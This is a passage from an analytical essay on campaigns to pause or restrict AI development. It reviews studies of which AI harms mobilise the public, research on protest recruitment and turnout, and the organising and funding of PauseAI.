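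A lack of victims can't be the whole explanation, because Three Mile Island had no identifiable dead either, and GM food had no victims at all. It may matter more that these incidents left campaigners with no obvious restriction to demand. Residents of Harrisburg could demand that Unit 1 stay shut, and European shoppers could demand that a supermarket change its ingredients. After a data breach, the natural demands are for better security and faster disclosure. The Philadelphia police objected to the two months it took to detect and report the tip, which a company could fix without pausing anything. The incidents were also over before most people heard of them, whereas Three Mile Island kept the country in suspense for days.

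### Whether to prepare for a warning shot

People who work on AI risk call an incident a "warning shot" if AI causes serious harm, or clearly could have, without causing an unrecoverable catastrophe. A warning shot is not necessarily a trigger event, because the public may ignore it. The 2026 incidents may be examples.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* argues for preparing before a warning shot, because major legislation on AI risk is unlikely without one and much of the public's reaction would depend on what people had seen and heard beforehand. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened less than two weeks before Three Mile Island, and reporters kept comparing the two. The essay therefore recommends realistic fiction about AI, alliances with other critics of the industry and detailed policies that are ready in advance. It acknowledges that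 it rests on about 50 hours of work and a single accident, but the German experience after Chernobyl and Fukushima also suggests that preparation matters.

Covid killed at least seven million people by official counts, and probably more than twice as many, yet it brought little lasting reform. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress provided only a small part of it. Members of the World Health Organization took more than three years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they postponed the hardest question, which was how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. If a disaster on that scale did not lead to serious prevention, an AI incident that killed a few dozen people might not either.

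The essay correctly answers that Three Mile Island changed public opinion quickly, but this does not really address the objection, which is about reform. By the essay's own account, the changes to the nuclear regulator were not very effective, and American reactor construction slowed largely because of economic trends and earlier regulation. The industry's efforts to regulate itself seem to have achieved more.

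Covid differed from the cases where campaigners succeeded because no large movement for pandemic prevention was ready to use it, and people didn't agree on a company or decision to blame. Many of those who did protest opposed lockdowns and vaccine rules, which burdened them immediately. A pause on AI might provoke a similar reaction if people thought it would take something away from them.

Preparation is probably worthwhile, since a list of local contacts and a draft bill take little effort to prepare and would be useful even without an accident. Relying on an accident is much riskier, because it might never happen or might happen too late to help. It might also persuade governments to spend more on AI for defence, or to require a new security test and otherwise leave development alone. Campaigners who want a pause would need to explain, within days, why such a test would not have prevented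 the accident.

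## Which AI harms move people to act

PauseAI and ControlAI have chosen to talk mainly about extinction and losing control of AI. Two recent message tests, one British and one American, suggest that this is close to the worst choice for reaching the general public. But the tests provide weaker evidence than their rankings suggest, and neither could have detected the rare people who reorganise their lives after hearing a warning about extinction.

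### Agreement, salience and action

Polls on AI measure several things that are easy to confuse: whether people agree with a policy when a pollster describes it, how much the issue is on their minds when they judge politics (its salience), and whether they do anything about it.

Public support for AI regulation is very high. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 89 per cent of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But saying yes to a pollster takes little effort, and people can favour a rule without being worried. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious, found that respondents supported six policies, including a "kill switch" for turning off AI in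 a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

Many people worry about AI, especially its effect on work. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, and that six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. One in five expected it to cause civil unrest, though hardly any of them have protested over AI themselves.

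Salience was much lower, at least in mid-2025. That June, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The survey predates the AI news of September 2026, so AI may well rank higher now.

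A ranking like this probably understates how much AI matters to people. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most of the public sees AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure. Someone who tells a pollster that unemployment is the country's biggest problem may be thinking partly of AI.

Internet searches are another rough measure of salience. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the subject signed by prominent researchers, but stayed very low overall. The first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park that November, made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old whose death led to a lawsuit over an AI chatbot. People search for many reasons, and a news story can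 double the figures for a week, so this is weak evidence about lasting concern, but it suggests that Raine's death interested more people in regulating AI than several years of warnings about human extinction.

Few people have acted: about 1,000 marched in London in November 2026, or roughly one British adult in 55,000. Voting is harder to interpret. According to Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, the governing Labour Party has lost more than half of the people who voted for it, and those leaving are the ones most worried about AI. Those who have given up on the political system tend to move to Reform UK, while those who think someone could still fix it tend to move to the Greens. Diffusion accepts that AI doesn't fully explain why voters left. People who have lost faith in a government may simply be more worried about everything.

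### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has run the most direct test of which AI harms make people willing to act. In its March 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about the harms of AI. The trial covered 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Because the trial was randomised, differences between the groups should mostly reflect the arguments. Social Change Lab also preregistered it, recording its plans beforehand, which gave the researchers less freedom to search for a striking result.

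Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, on an index of willingness to act. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Job loss is the harm people mention most often without prompting, according to Transcend Media Service's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (2026), yet it scored well below environmental harm, which suggests that people's worries are a poor guide to what they will act on.

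Because the strongest argument scored exactly 100, the index almost certainly measures each harm relative to the others. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act against extinction, or that the environmental argument was seven times as effective. In an invented example, people rate their willingness to act from 1 to 7, and the index is set at 0 for an average of 3.6 and at 100 for an average of 3.9. Extinction's 14 would then be an average of about 3.64, roughly a quarter of a point behind the environment. If 0 meant no willingness at all, the same two scores would describe a much larger difference. Readers therefore need the original averages and their margins of error to interpret the index.

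More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This is the most valuable part of the trial because it measures what people did rather than what they predicted they would do. But the overall figure doesn't show which argument produced the signatures, and differences between arguments would be hard to detect. If Social Change Lab split its participants evenly and gave each of them one argument, about 315 people read each. With around a quarter of them signing, two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points before one could reasonably rule out chance. Eleven arguments also make 55 pairs, and two or three of those would differ by that much through chance alone.

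The gap between the environment and extinction is the least likely to be due to chance, since they ranked at opposite ends. I am more cautious about the order in the middle, and about treating a signature on the petition as evidence that someone would march. People signed in a few moments at a computer, just after reading about the subject, and the petition asked for regulation, which most people already favour, rather than a pause.

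In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier funding application, Social Change Lab listed the main danger as messages that work in a controlled setting but fail in real campaigns. It also named the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. That fund has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so it has an interest in the finding that environmental harm moves people most. But Social Change Lab had also raised money for work on the AI safety movement, whose supporters would probably have preferred a different result. Preregistration offers some protection against bias from either source.

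Independent evidence supports part of the finding. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulating AI. The experiment can't confirm the ranking because it measured agreement and did not compare the environment with other harms.

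### Anger and fear

Among emotions, only anger predicted willingness to act in the Social Change Lab trial; fear and anxiety did not. People were also more willing to act against harms already happening and against harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for.

This fits a 2008 meta-analysis by van Zomeren and colleagues, in which anger and resentment predicted collective action better than less emotional judgements of unfairness. It also fits Social Change Lab's existing view, set out in Waging Nonviolence in 2025, that movements start with anger at a shared injustice. But the study randomised only what people read, so the link between anger and action may not be causal. Someone who already resents technology companies may both get angrier when reading any argument against AI and be more willing to sign a petition, even if the anger itself has no effect on signing.

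Anger may also do more to spread a message than to get people to act on it. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research in which outrage helped petitions circulate on social media but did not always lead more people to sign them.

If anger does cause action, extinction may have scored badly because of how campaigners describe it. People get angry when they have somebody to blame. A data centre has an owner and a council that approved it, but a warning that AI might kill everyone can sound like a warning about an asteroid, which is nobody's fault. Campaigners could instead describe extinction as a gamble that a few companies are taking with other people's lives. A trial comparing the two descriptions would show whether the public is unmoved by the danger itself or only by how it is usually described.

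The messenger could also matter. Engagious told respondents to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

### Jobs and children in the American test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. For each question, they picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person therefore saw each message three or four times.

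In maximum difference scaling, people pick the best and worst messages from a set, so they can't rate everything as very important, as respondents often do. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero.

Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons did modestly well, particularly among the oldest respondents and Trump voters.

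According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. This exception could matter to a campaign that wants large street protests, since students were prominent in the movement against the Vietnam War.

With only three messages per theme, one bad slogan can also lower a whole theme's score. A line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three different messages about extinction might also have done better, though probably not well enough to overtake jobs.

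A more serious problem is that people are poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial by Ganga Shreedhar and colleagues. People said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but when the researchers tried different messages on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and pictures of floods worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues measured only what people said. Their method also only compares the messages with each other, so extinction could come last whether all 18 were highly effective or none was.

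| | Social Change Lab | Trippenbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Britain, March 2026 | United States, October 2025 |
| Participants | 3,467 | 1,063 |
| Material | 11 arguments | 18 short messages on six themes |
| Measure | Willingness to act, and signatures on a real petition | Which messages people thought most and least likely to make them act |
| Strongest subject | Environment | Jobs |
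| Weakest subject | Extinction | Existential risk |

The American test left out the environment, so the two tests do not disagree about it. Job loss ranked above extinction in both, but they differ on how much it moves people. Focus groups reported by Trippenbach and colleagues may help explain why job loss scored only middling in Britain. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who retrains is a little like the student who avoided the draft by re-enrolling in college, because both have an individual way out that makes collective action less urgent.

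The American paper's four authors all work on influencing the public or policy. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra is at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They know the practical side of the subject well, but their organisations have reason to favour the conclusion that better messages could mobilise the public. They openly aim to use everyday concerns to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

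Trippenbach and colleagues' most useful finding for a campaign without a direct stake comes from Seismic's five-country survey. They used answers to 15 questions about AI and the world to sort respondents into 20 groups, then looked for groups that were both worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. One such group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, use AI eagerly and fear for their own jobs. Another, the World Guardians, are more affluent and think their jobs are fairly safe, but are almost twice as likely as average to worry about what AI will do to future generations, which makes them look very much like conscience constituents. Trippenbach and colleagues estimate that the five countries have 31 million World Guardians and 20 million Tech-Positive Urbanites. Both groups say they vote and take part in civic life more than most people, which is encouraging for campaigners, though many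 people in these groups have presumably never heard of PauseAI.

### Why extinction might fail to register

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe. A slogan saying that everyone will die might therefore catch people's attention but not hold it.

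People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months, but most people guess far less, and even educated people who know about the bias make this mistake. So a scenario in which AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within a year or two feels like fiction.

The remaining barrier is that people have no personal reference point for an AI takeover. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a child in trouble, but people have only experienced an AI takeover through films.

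Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these mechanisms in the case of AI. The theory about death has the weakest support. In the Many Labs 4 project, about 20 laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which thinking about death had appeared to make people defend their worldview, and they found no such effect. Misjudging exponential growth would also weaken warnings about mass unemployment, yet job loss ranked first. The finding about personal relevance is mostly about memory, and people can remember a message without being moved to march.

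The nuclear freeze is a counterexample, because it asked people to think about their own deaths in a war that had never happened and still drew the largest American protest crowd of its time. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear danger was not abstract in the 1980s, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of European and Asian cities. The distinction is reasonable, though it fits Europe better than New York, where many of the marchers had been born after the war. It also implies that the third barrier matters much more than the first. If so, campaigning about extinction might become easier after an incident that gave people something to picture.

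### Has concern about losing control fallen?

Some people who want campaigners to stop warning about extinction cite a figure from Seismic, according to which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Such a steep fall, during a period full of warnings, would suggest that the warnings had failed or even backfired.

But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, say that concern held steady at around 60 per cent, citing Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey of several countries. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the earlier figure of 67 per cent presumably comes from another poll, perhaps with different countries or a different question. The wording alone could account for a gap of 31 points, because people who say they are concerned when asked about losing control of AI may not choose it from a long list of worries.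 After Three Mile Island, too, opinion seemed to have moved a lot or hardly at all depending on the question. Unless somebody has put the same question to comparable samples in both years, the two percentages are not good evidence of a fall.

In experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different accounts of AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Accounts of a future catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that present harms still worried people more.

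This finding counts against a common criticism, that talk of extinction distracts the public from people whom AI is already hurting. It also casts doubt on the idea that people reflexively reject any message about mass death, since these messages did raise concern. But Hoes and Gilardi studied what people worry about. Extinction could still crowd out other causes in newspapers, which have limited space, and among donors, who have limited money. Greater concern also doesn't necessarily bring anyone to a protest.

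### The case for leading with extinction

Campaigners who lead with extinction can accept most of this evidence and still defend their approach, because a message that fails to move most people may move a few to drastic action. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike, and it is hard to imagine many people doing that over a data centre's water use. Trippenbach and colleagues concede in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community, themselves included, to act.

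Neither message test could have measured this. Suppose that one person in 1,000 who reads about extinction becomes a committed organiser. A group of 315 would have a 73 per cent chance of containing none, and a single organiser's answers would barely change the average. Yet the same rate across Britain would produce about 55,000 organisers, more than the AI campaigns could use.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the rate, or whether it is higher for extinction than for other harms. A parent who blames a chatbot for a child's death may campaign for the rest of their life. Today's activists are also a misleading sample, because it excludes people who heard the message and were not moved by it. Many activists come from circles where people already enjoyed long arguments about the far future. The supply of such people could be running out, though the growth of PauseAI's London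 marches suggests that it has not run out yet.

A second defence is that campaigns can also persuade legislators directly. ControlAI, with three full-time staff, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A legislator can spend half an hour questioning an expert, while a survey respondent reads a few paragraphs, so an argument that fails in a survey may still persuade a legislator. But publicly backing a measure carries little political risk. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when an issue has low salience, lobbyists and institutions tend to decide the outcome, and the AI industry has far more lobbyists than the campaigns do. Legislators who accept the argument may still want some sign that voters care before they oppose the industry.

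A campaigner who thinks AI might kill everyone but talks only about electricity bills because that message tests better is hiding their real reason from the people they are trying to recruit. That seems wrong even if it works. It is also risky, because campaigners write a great deal online and a journalist could easily find out what they believe. Supporters who joined because of electricity bills might then feel used.

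A campaigner who sincerely objects to both job losses and the risk of extinction can honestly talk first about whichever matters more to the listener, as long as they don't conceal the other. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning both harms would not make people less worried about either. A separate difficulty is that people who join over one grievance may not support a pause.

### Measuring breadth and intensity

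Better data could settle much of the disagreement about how many people each harm moves and how strongly. Campaigners could send many people an invitation that is identical except for a randomly chosen opening about extinction, jobs, children or the environment, then record who signs up, comes to the march and is still active six months later. Hours volunteered would be especially informative, because one organiser can be worth hundreds of signatures.

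Such a trial would have to be much bigger than the existing ones. It would need about 23,500 people per message to distinguish a message that creates one organiser per 1,000 people from one that creates two. Shreedhar and colleagues reached 350,000 people on social media, so a trial of this size is feasible, although following people for six months would take more work than counting clicks. Asking marchers what first brought them to the cause would be easier but, like the 1988 survey of animal rights protesters, would leave out everyone who stayed at home.

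There are too few legislators for a trial of this kind, but researchers could still send different briefings to randomly chosen members of parliament and record who asked for a meeting, tabled a question or signed a motion. A large difference might show up even among 650 people.

If the extinction message attracted fewer sign-ups but several times as many regular volunteers, PauseAI would have good reason to keep using it, at least for recruiting organisers. If it attracted fewer of both, the argument from intensity would be much weaker, and campaigners who still led with extinction would have to justify doing so by its effect on legislators or by the case for honesty.

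## How sympathisers become participants

Persuading people does not increase turnout at a march if they never hear about it, or if they plan to go and then choose to do something else. In 1983 the Dutch social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of a community near Amsterdam before and after a demonstration in The Hague against the cruise missiles that NATO planned to station in the Netherlands. They interviewed both people who went and people who stayed at home, so they could see at what stage the peace movement had lost its sympathisers.

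### Where campaigns lose people

*Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (Klandermans and Oegema, 1987) divides the path to a demonstration into four steps. A person has to sympathise with the movement, hear from it, become motivated to go, and overcome any obstacles, such as illness or a missed train. Each step needs different work from the organisers, because a better argument won't help somebody who has no way of getting to the march.

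According to the figures usually quoted from the study, 74 per cent of residents sympathised, the campaign reached 59 per cent, 10 per cent intended to go and 4 per cent went. These figures are approximate, because the sample was small and the 4 per cent was only a handful of people. But 4 per cent is plausible, because about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague that day, just under 4 per cent of the Dutch population.

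The table applies these figures to 1,000 residents. The last two columns show how many would have marched if the campaign had done better at only one step.

| Step | People left | Share who passed the step | Marchers if everyone had passed it | Marchers if the share had been 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathised | 740 | 74% | 54 | 45 |
| Heard from the campaign | 590 | 80% | 50 | 45 |
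| Intended to go | 100 | 17% | 236 | 64 |
| Went | 40 | 40% | 100 | 50 |

The campaign lost by far the most people, 490 of the 1,000, between hearing about the demonstration and deciding to go. Converting every remaining resident to the cause would have added only 14 marchers, and probably fewer, because the converts would have been less keen than the existing sympathisers. If everyone who intended to go had caught a train, 60 more people would have marched. That may have been the easiest improvement, since these people needed no persuading.

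The Dutch peace movement would have achieved little by reaching more people, because it had already reached four in five of its sympathisers with help from churches, unions and political parties. AI campaigns are in a very different position. About one in 15 of the Dutch sympathisers the campaign reached went to The Hague. At that rate, a march of 1,000 people, like the one in London in November 2026, requires reaching about 15,000 sympathisers, and a march of a million requires reaching nearly 15 million.

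By November tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's British campaign, so London's turnout was roughly what the Dutch rate would predict from that list alone. People who sign up should be keener than the average sympathiser, which should raise turnout, but many of them presumably live hours from London. Most Britons who want AI regulated are not on the list. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the AI campaigns are short of people to invite at least as much as people who would accept.

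Campaigns to restrict AI seem to do well at the last step, getting people who intend to come to turn up. More than 100 people signed up for PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and about 75 came. For the February 2026 march, 227 signed up on PauseAI's page. If PauseAI brought half of the roughly 300 marchers and its partner, Pull the Plug, brought the other half, about two-thirds of those who signed up came. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, thinks PauseAI's share of the crowd was larger than half. These rates are well above the Dutch 40 per cent, perhaps because filling in a form is a firmer promise than telling an interviewer that you mean to go.

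### Being asked by someone you know

Nobody in the Dutch study took part unless the campaign had reached them (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010, *Patterns of Mobilisation*). Leaflets, posters and advertisements reached more people than personal contacts did, but knowing somebody who planned to go motivated people much more. Acquaintances help spread news between circles of friends, while close friends are better at getting somebody to act on it. Personal invitations are therefore a promising way to keep more people at the step where the Dutch campaign lost the most.

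Some of the best evidence comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that took mostly white students from the North to Mississippi to register black voters. The work was dangerous. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers in June, just as the first volunteers were arriving. The sociologist Doug McAdam found the original application forms and, in a 1986 paper, compared about 720 applicants who went with about 240 who withdrew beforehand.

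All of these people had sympathised enough to apply, and McAdam found that those who went to Mississippi believed in the cause about as strongly as those who dropped out. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had more experience of civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other volunteers. A friend who is going can supply courage and information, and makes it embarrassing to drop out, but friends and relatives can also hold people back. In 1993 McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen studied the same applicants again and concluded that knowing other volunteers was not enough by itself. It also mattered whether the people an applicant cared about approved, and whether going fitted how the applicant saw themselves.

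Most of the volunteers stood to gain nothing from black Mississippians voting, which is encouraging for campaigns whose supporters have no direct stake. But spending a summer in Mississippi was a far greater sacrifice than giving up a Saturday afternoon in London, and personal ties may matter less when the sacrifice is small.

The protests of 15 February 2003 against the coming invasion of Iraq support this doubt. Walgrave and Klandermans analysed surveys of marchers in eight countries and found that half neither belonged to an organisation staging the protest nor knew anyone who did. The share was 62 per cent in Britain and the United States but only 27 per cent in Italy, though researchers there questioned people on trains to Rome, who had probably planned their trip further in advance. Belgium's largest demonstration, the White March, likewise relied heavily on newspapers and television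 to spread the word.

So a cause can draw a large crowd without recruiting everyone through friends, if news coverage publicises the march beforehand. The Iraq protests had the advantage of a single date, a war weeks away and saturation coverage. A march against AI gets a few articles, most of them published afterwards. Protesters with no tie to the organisers also don't necessarily come alone, since two friends who belong to no organisation may still persuade each other to go.

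Like the survey of animal rights protesters, these surveys left out everyone who stayed at home. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017) notes that researchers rarely compare participants with non-participants, because they would have to start the study before anyone knows who will go. The Dutch study and the Freedom Summer forms are therefore unusually valuable, though both are now old.

Friendship can also connect people who are harmed directly with people who aren't. Druckman, Ognyanova and Lazer surveyed Americans about the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and found that weak ties between people outside the movement helped it grow from a small protest into a national one. Black people mobilised one another through social media, and prompted friends who were not black to protest by telling them about their own encounters with racism. An illustrator who has lost commissions to AI could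 likewise mobilise friends whose jobs are safe by telling them about the loss. It is harder to see who could give such a first-hand account in a campaign about the risk of human extinction.

Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, used data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations to study who asks other people to come. The most active recruiters were committed to the cause and also had friends who were open to protesting.

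This could be a particular problem for AI campaigns. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told a podcast that its protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", Transformer reported. If she is right, the people with the strongest convictions about AI are unlikely to march, and their friends often share their temperament. That would explain why the early protests were tiny, although there were also few researchers and engineers who took AI risk seriously in 2023. Her explanation applies less as the campaigns attract people from outside those circles.

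PauseAI UK has partly solved this problem by holding a conference or talk around the same time as a protest. People sign up more readily to hear a speaker than to march, and organisers can then ask them to do both. Newcomers can also meet somebody before they protest.

### Keeping people once they have come

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared strong and weak local chapters of two American associations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists. In some chapters, a few dedicated people did nearly everything. Others were good at mobilising, which meant asking as many people as possible for something easy, such as a signature. The strongest chapters did this too, but they also organised, by which Han meant giving members responsibility, putting them in teams and training them to recruit and lead others.

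Organising takes much longer per person than sending an email, and its benefit comes later, if the people a chapter trains go on to train others. Han's comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, because a chapter with talented members will find it easier to give them responsibility. But it is consistent with *The social psychology of protest*, in which van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) concluded from their work on migrants that people who discuss politics within their networks come to see their complaints as shared and to believe that acting together could work. A mailing list gives people little opportunity for such discussion.

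Not everybody needs to become an organiser. Organisers tend to ask people they already know, and once a network has enough active members, each extra one adds less than the last, as Klandermans explains in *Collective Action* (2015). The people who accept often know that others are free-riding on their work. They do it because they care a great deal and suspect that nobody else will. Olson's free-rider problem therefore applies to organising as well as to marching, and probably more strongly, because organising takes up years of evenings rather than a single afternoon.

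### How one person can stop a crowd

People also look at what others are doing before they join in. In a simple 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person joins once the number of others already acting reaches that person's threshold.

In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, so the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins them, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

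If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, and their average thresholds differ by only a hundredth of a person, but the original crowd produces a riot of 100 people and the other produces one rioter. A reporter who saw only the results would probably conclude that the original crowd was full of radicals and the other was full of law-abiding citizens.

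One more person willing to start would have been enough for the whole second crowd to riot. If the vandal had brought such a friend, there would have been two rioters, then four, and soon everyone. This is an argument for having organisers who turn up even when hardly anyone else does. It is also a reason not to treat a change in turnout as evidence that opinion has changed.

Real crowds are more complicated than the threshold model. Nobody can observe a threshold directly, and Granovetter recognised that a friend's decision to join may count for more than a stranger's. People usually decide whether to go to a march before they can see who else has come, so they have to act on what they expect. Klandermans describes how people who expect few others to come may see no point in going, which keeps turnout low.

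Campaigners can try to get around this by collecting conditional promises. In September 2025 the publicity for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, included a pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people made the same pledge. The condition means that nobody who signs has to risk marching with only a few others. But signers don't have to do anything until the total is reached, so some will not keep their promise. If 40 per cent kept it, the same rate as among the Dutch who intended to go, 100,000 pledges would produce 40,000 marchers.

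### The Hong Kong experiments

Davide Cantoni and colleagues found that people were less likely to join a protest when they learned it would be bigger than expected. They tested this in Hong Kong in 2016, before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July. Under Granovetter's account of thresholds, such news should bring out more people.

Researchers asked more than 1,200 students at one university whether they planned to join a protest march and how many others they thought would. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group how many of their fellow students were planning to go. Students who had guessed too low became less likely to march after learning the number, while those who had guessed too high became more likely to. Economists call this strategic substitution, because each person treats other people's participation as a replacement for their own. A similar later experiment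 on climate protests found the same pattern.

This is a milder kind of free-riding than Olson's. Purely selfish students would have stayed at home whatever they heard. These students were apparently willing to march if they thought the movement needed them, and stayed at home if it seemed to have enough people already.

Granovetter's model could still be right about protests that are just starting. Hong Kong's 1 July march was an established event that drew large crowds, so nobody who went had to fear being alone. At a small protest, each new arrival makes the event look less ridiculous and the next person more comfortable, an effect that disappears once the crowd is in the tens of thousands. If that is right, news of a high expected turnout should help a small protest and may hurt a large one. The AI marches are small enough that thresholds probably matter more, but no one has tested this,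 and the experiments give campaigners reason to worry about trying to fill a march by announcing that it will be huge. An honest message that combines both findings would tell people that their friends are coming and that the march still needs them.

In 2017, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, including Cantoni, offered randomly chosen students money to help estimate the size of the crowd at that year's march, a task that required them to attend. The students they paid were more likely to go to the next year's march, when nobody paid them, but only if many students in the same year and subject had also received the offer.

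Marching seems to have changed people's habits or friendships when they did it with others they would soon see again, but evidently it did not convert people by itself. Ten new marchers from one university department may therefore help an AI campaign more than ten from different towns. This also means that a chapter shouldn't judge a small protest only by the attention it gets. When PauseAI US protested outside the Capitol in 2026, passers-by took little notice, but volunteers had come from as far away as Idaho and Alaska, and at least one first-time protester went home wanting to do it again.

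The participants were students at one university, in a city where protesters faced an increasingly authoritarian government, so the size of the effects may differ in other settings. But both experiments were randomised, which makes them much stronger evidence than surveys of marchers.

### Who does the organising, and who pays

PauseAI started with one founder, Joep Meindertsma, and an online chat server. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer every month. Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation that had about 30 local groups in spring 2026 and aimed to have 75 by the end of the year.

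A much smaller group of people does most of the work. In spring 2026 PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Miller hopes eventually to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, so that every member of parliament hears from about 20 of them, though 10,000 spread over 650 constituencies would be about 15 each. Growing from 20 volunteers to 10,000 would take nine doublings.

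Miller gave this a 20 per cent chance of happening before AI transforms society, and about 50 per cent if PauseAI UK had ten staff. Miller was raising money at the time, though these guesses also show a fair amount of doubt. Miller also planned to count anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at events, as a dedicated volunteer, which is less time than "dedicated" suggests.

PauseAI tries to grow the way Han recommends, by training organisers who can train others. About 80 people from 15 countries attended its conference in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian group. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city to help a local leader with the first event, then keeps in touch through monthly calls so the group can survive if its leader moves away. PauseAI France has more than 100 paying members and its own staff, and started ten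 local groups in about half a year.

Volunteers also make it easier for one another to take part. One of the founders of PauseAI Australia spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, got a meeting, and left it confused and demoralised. The group now shares sample emails and sends an experienced volunteer with newcomers to their first meeting. Like giving a Dutch peace marcher a lift to the station, this practical help probably does more for a campaign than another article about the dangers of AI.

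All this is fragile because the campaigns have little money. PauseAI's international organisation had run on less than $600,000 since 2023. In mid-2026 it expected to run out of money in October, and said it needed about $300,000 a year to survive and $1 million to grow as planned. PauseAI UK cost around £100,000 a year, and the international organisation had promised to fund it only until the end of June. The British and French groups were both still organising protests in November, so either donors came forward or people worked unpaid.

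Leading the Future, a network of political funding groups backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry, Transformer reported. That is about 170 times what PauseAI had raised in three years. The money serves different purposes, since local groups rely on volunteers rather than television advertising. But a campaign that has to spend the spring raising money for summer salaries will find it difficult to train anyone.

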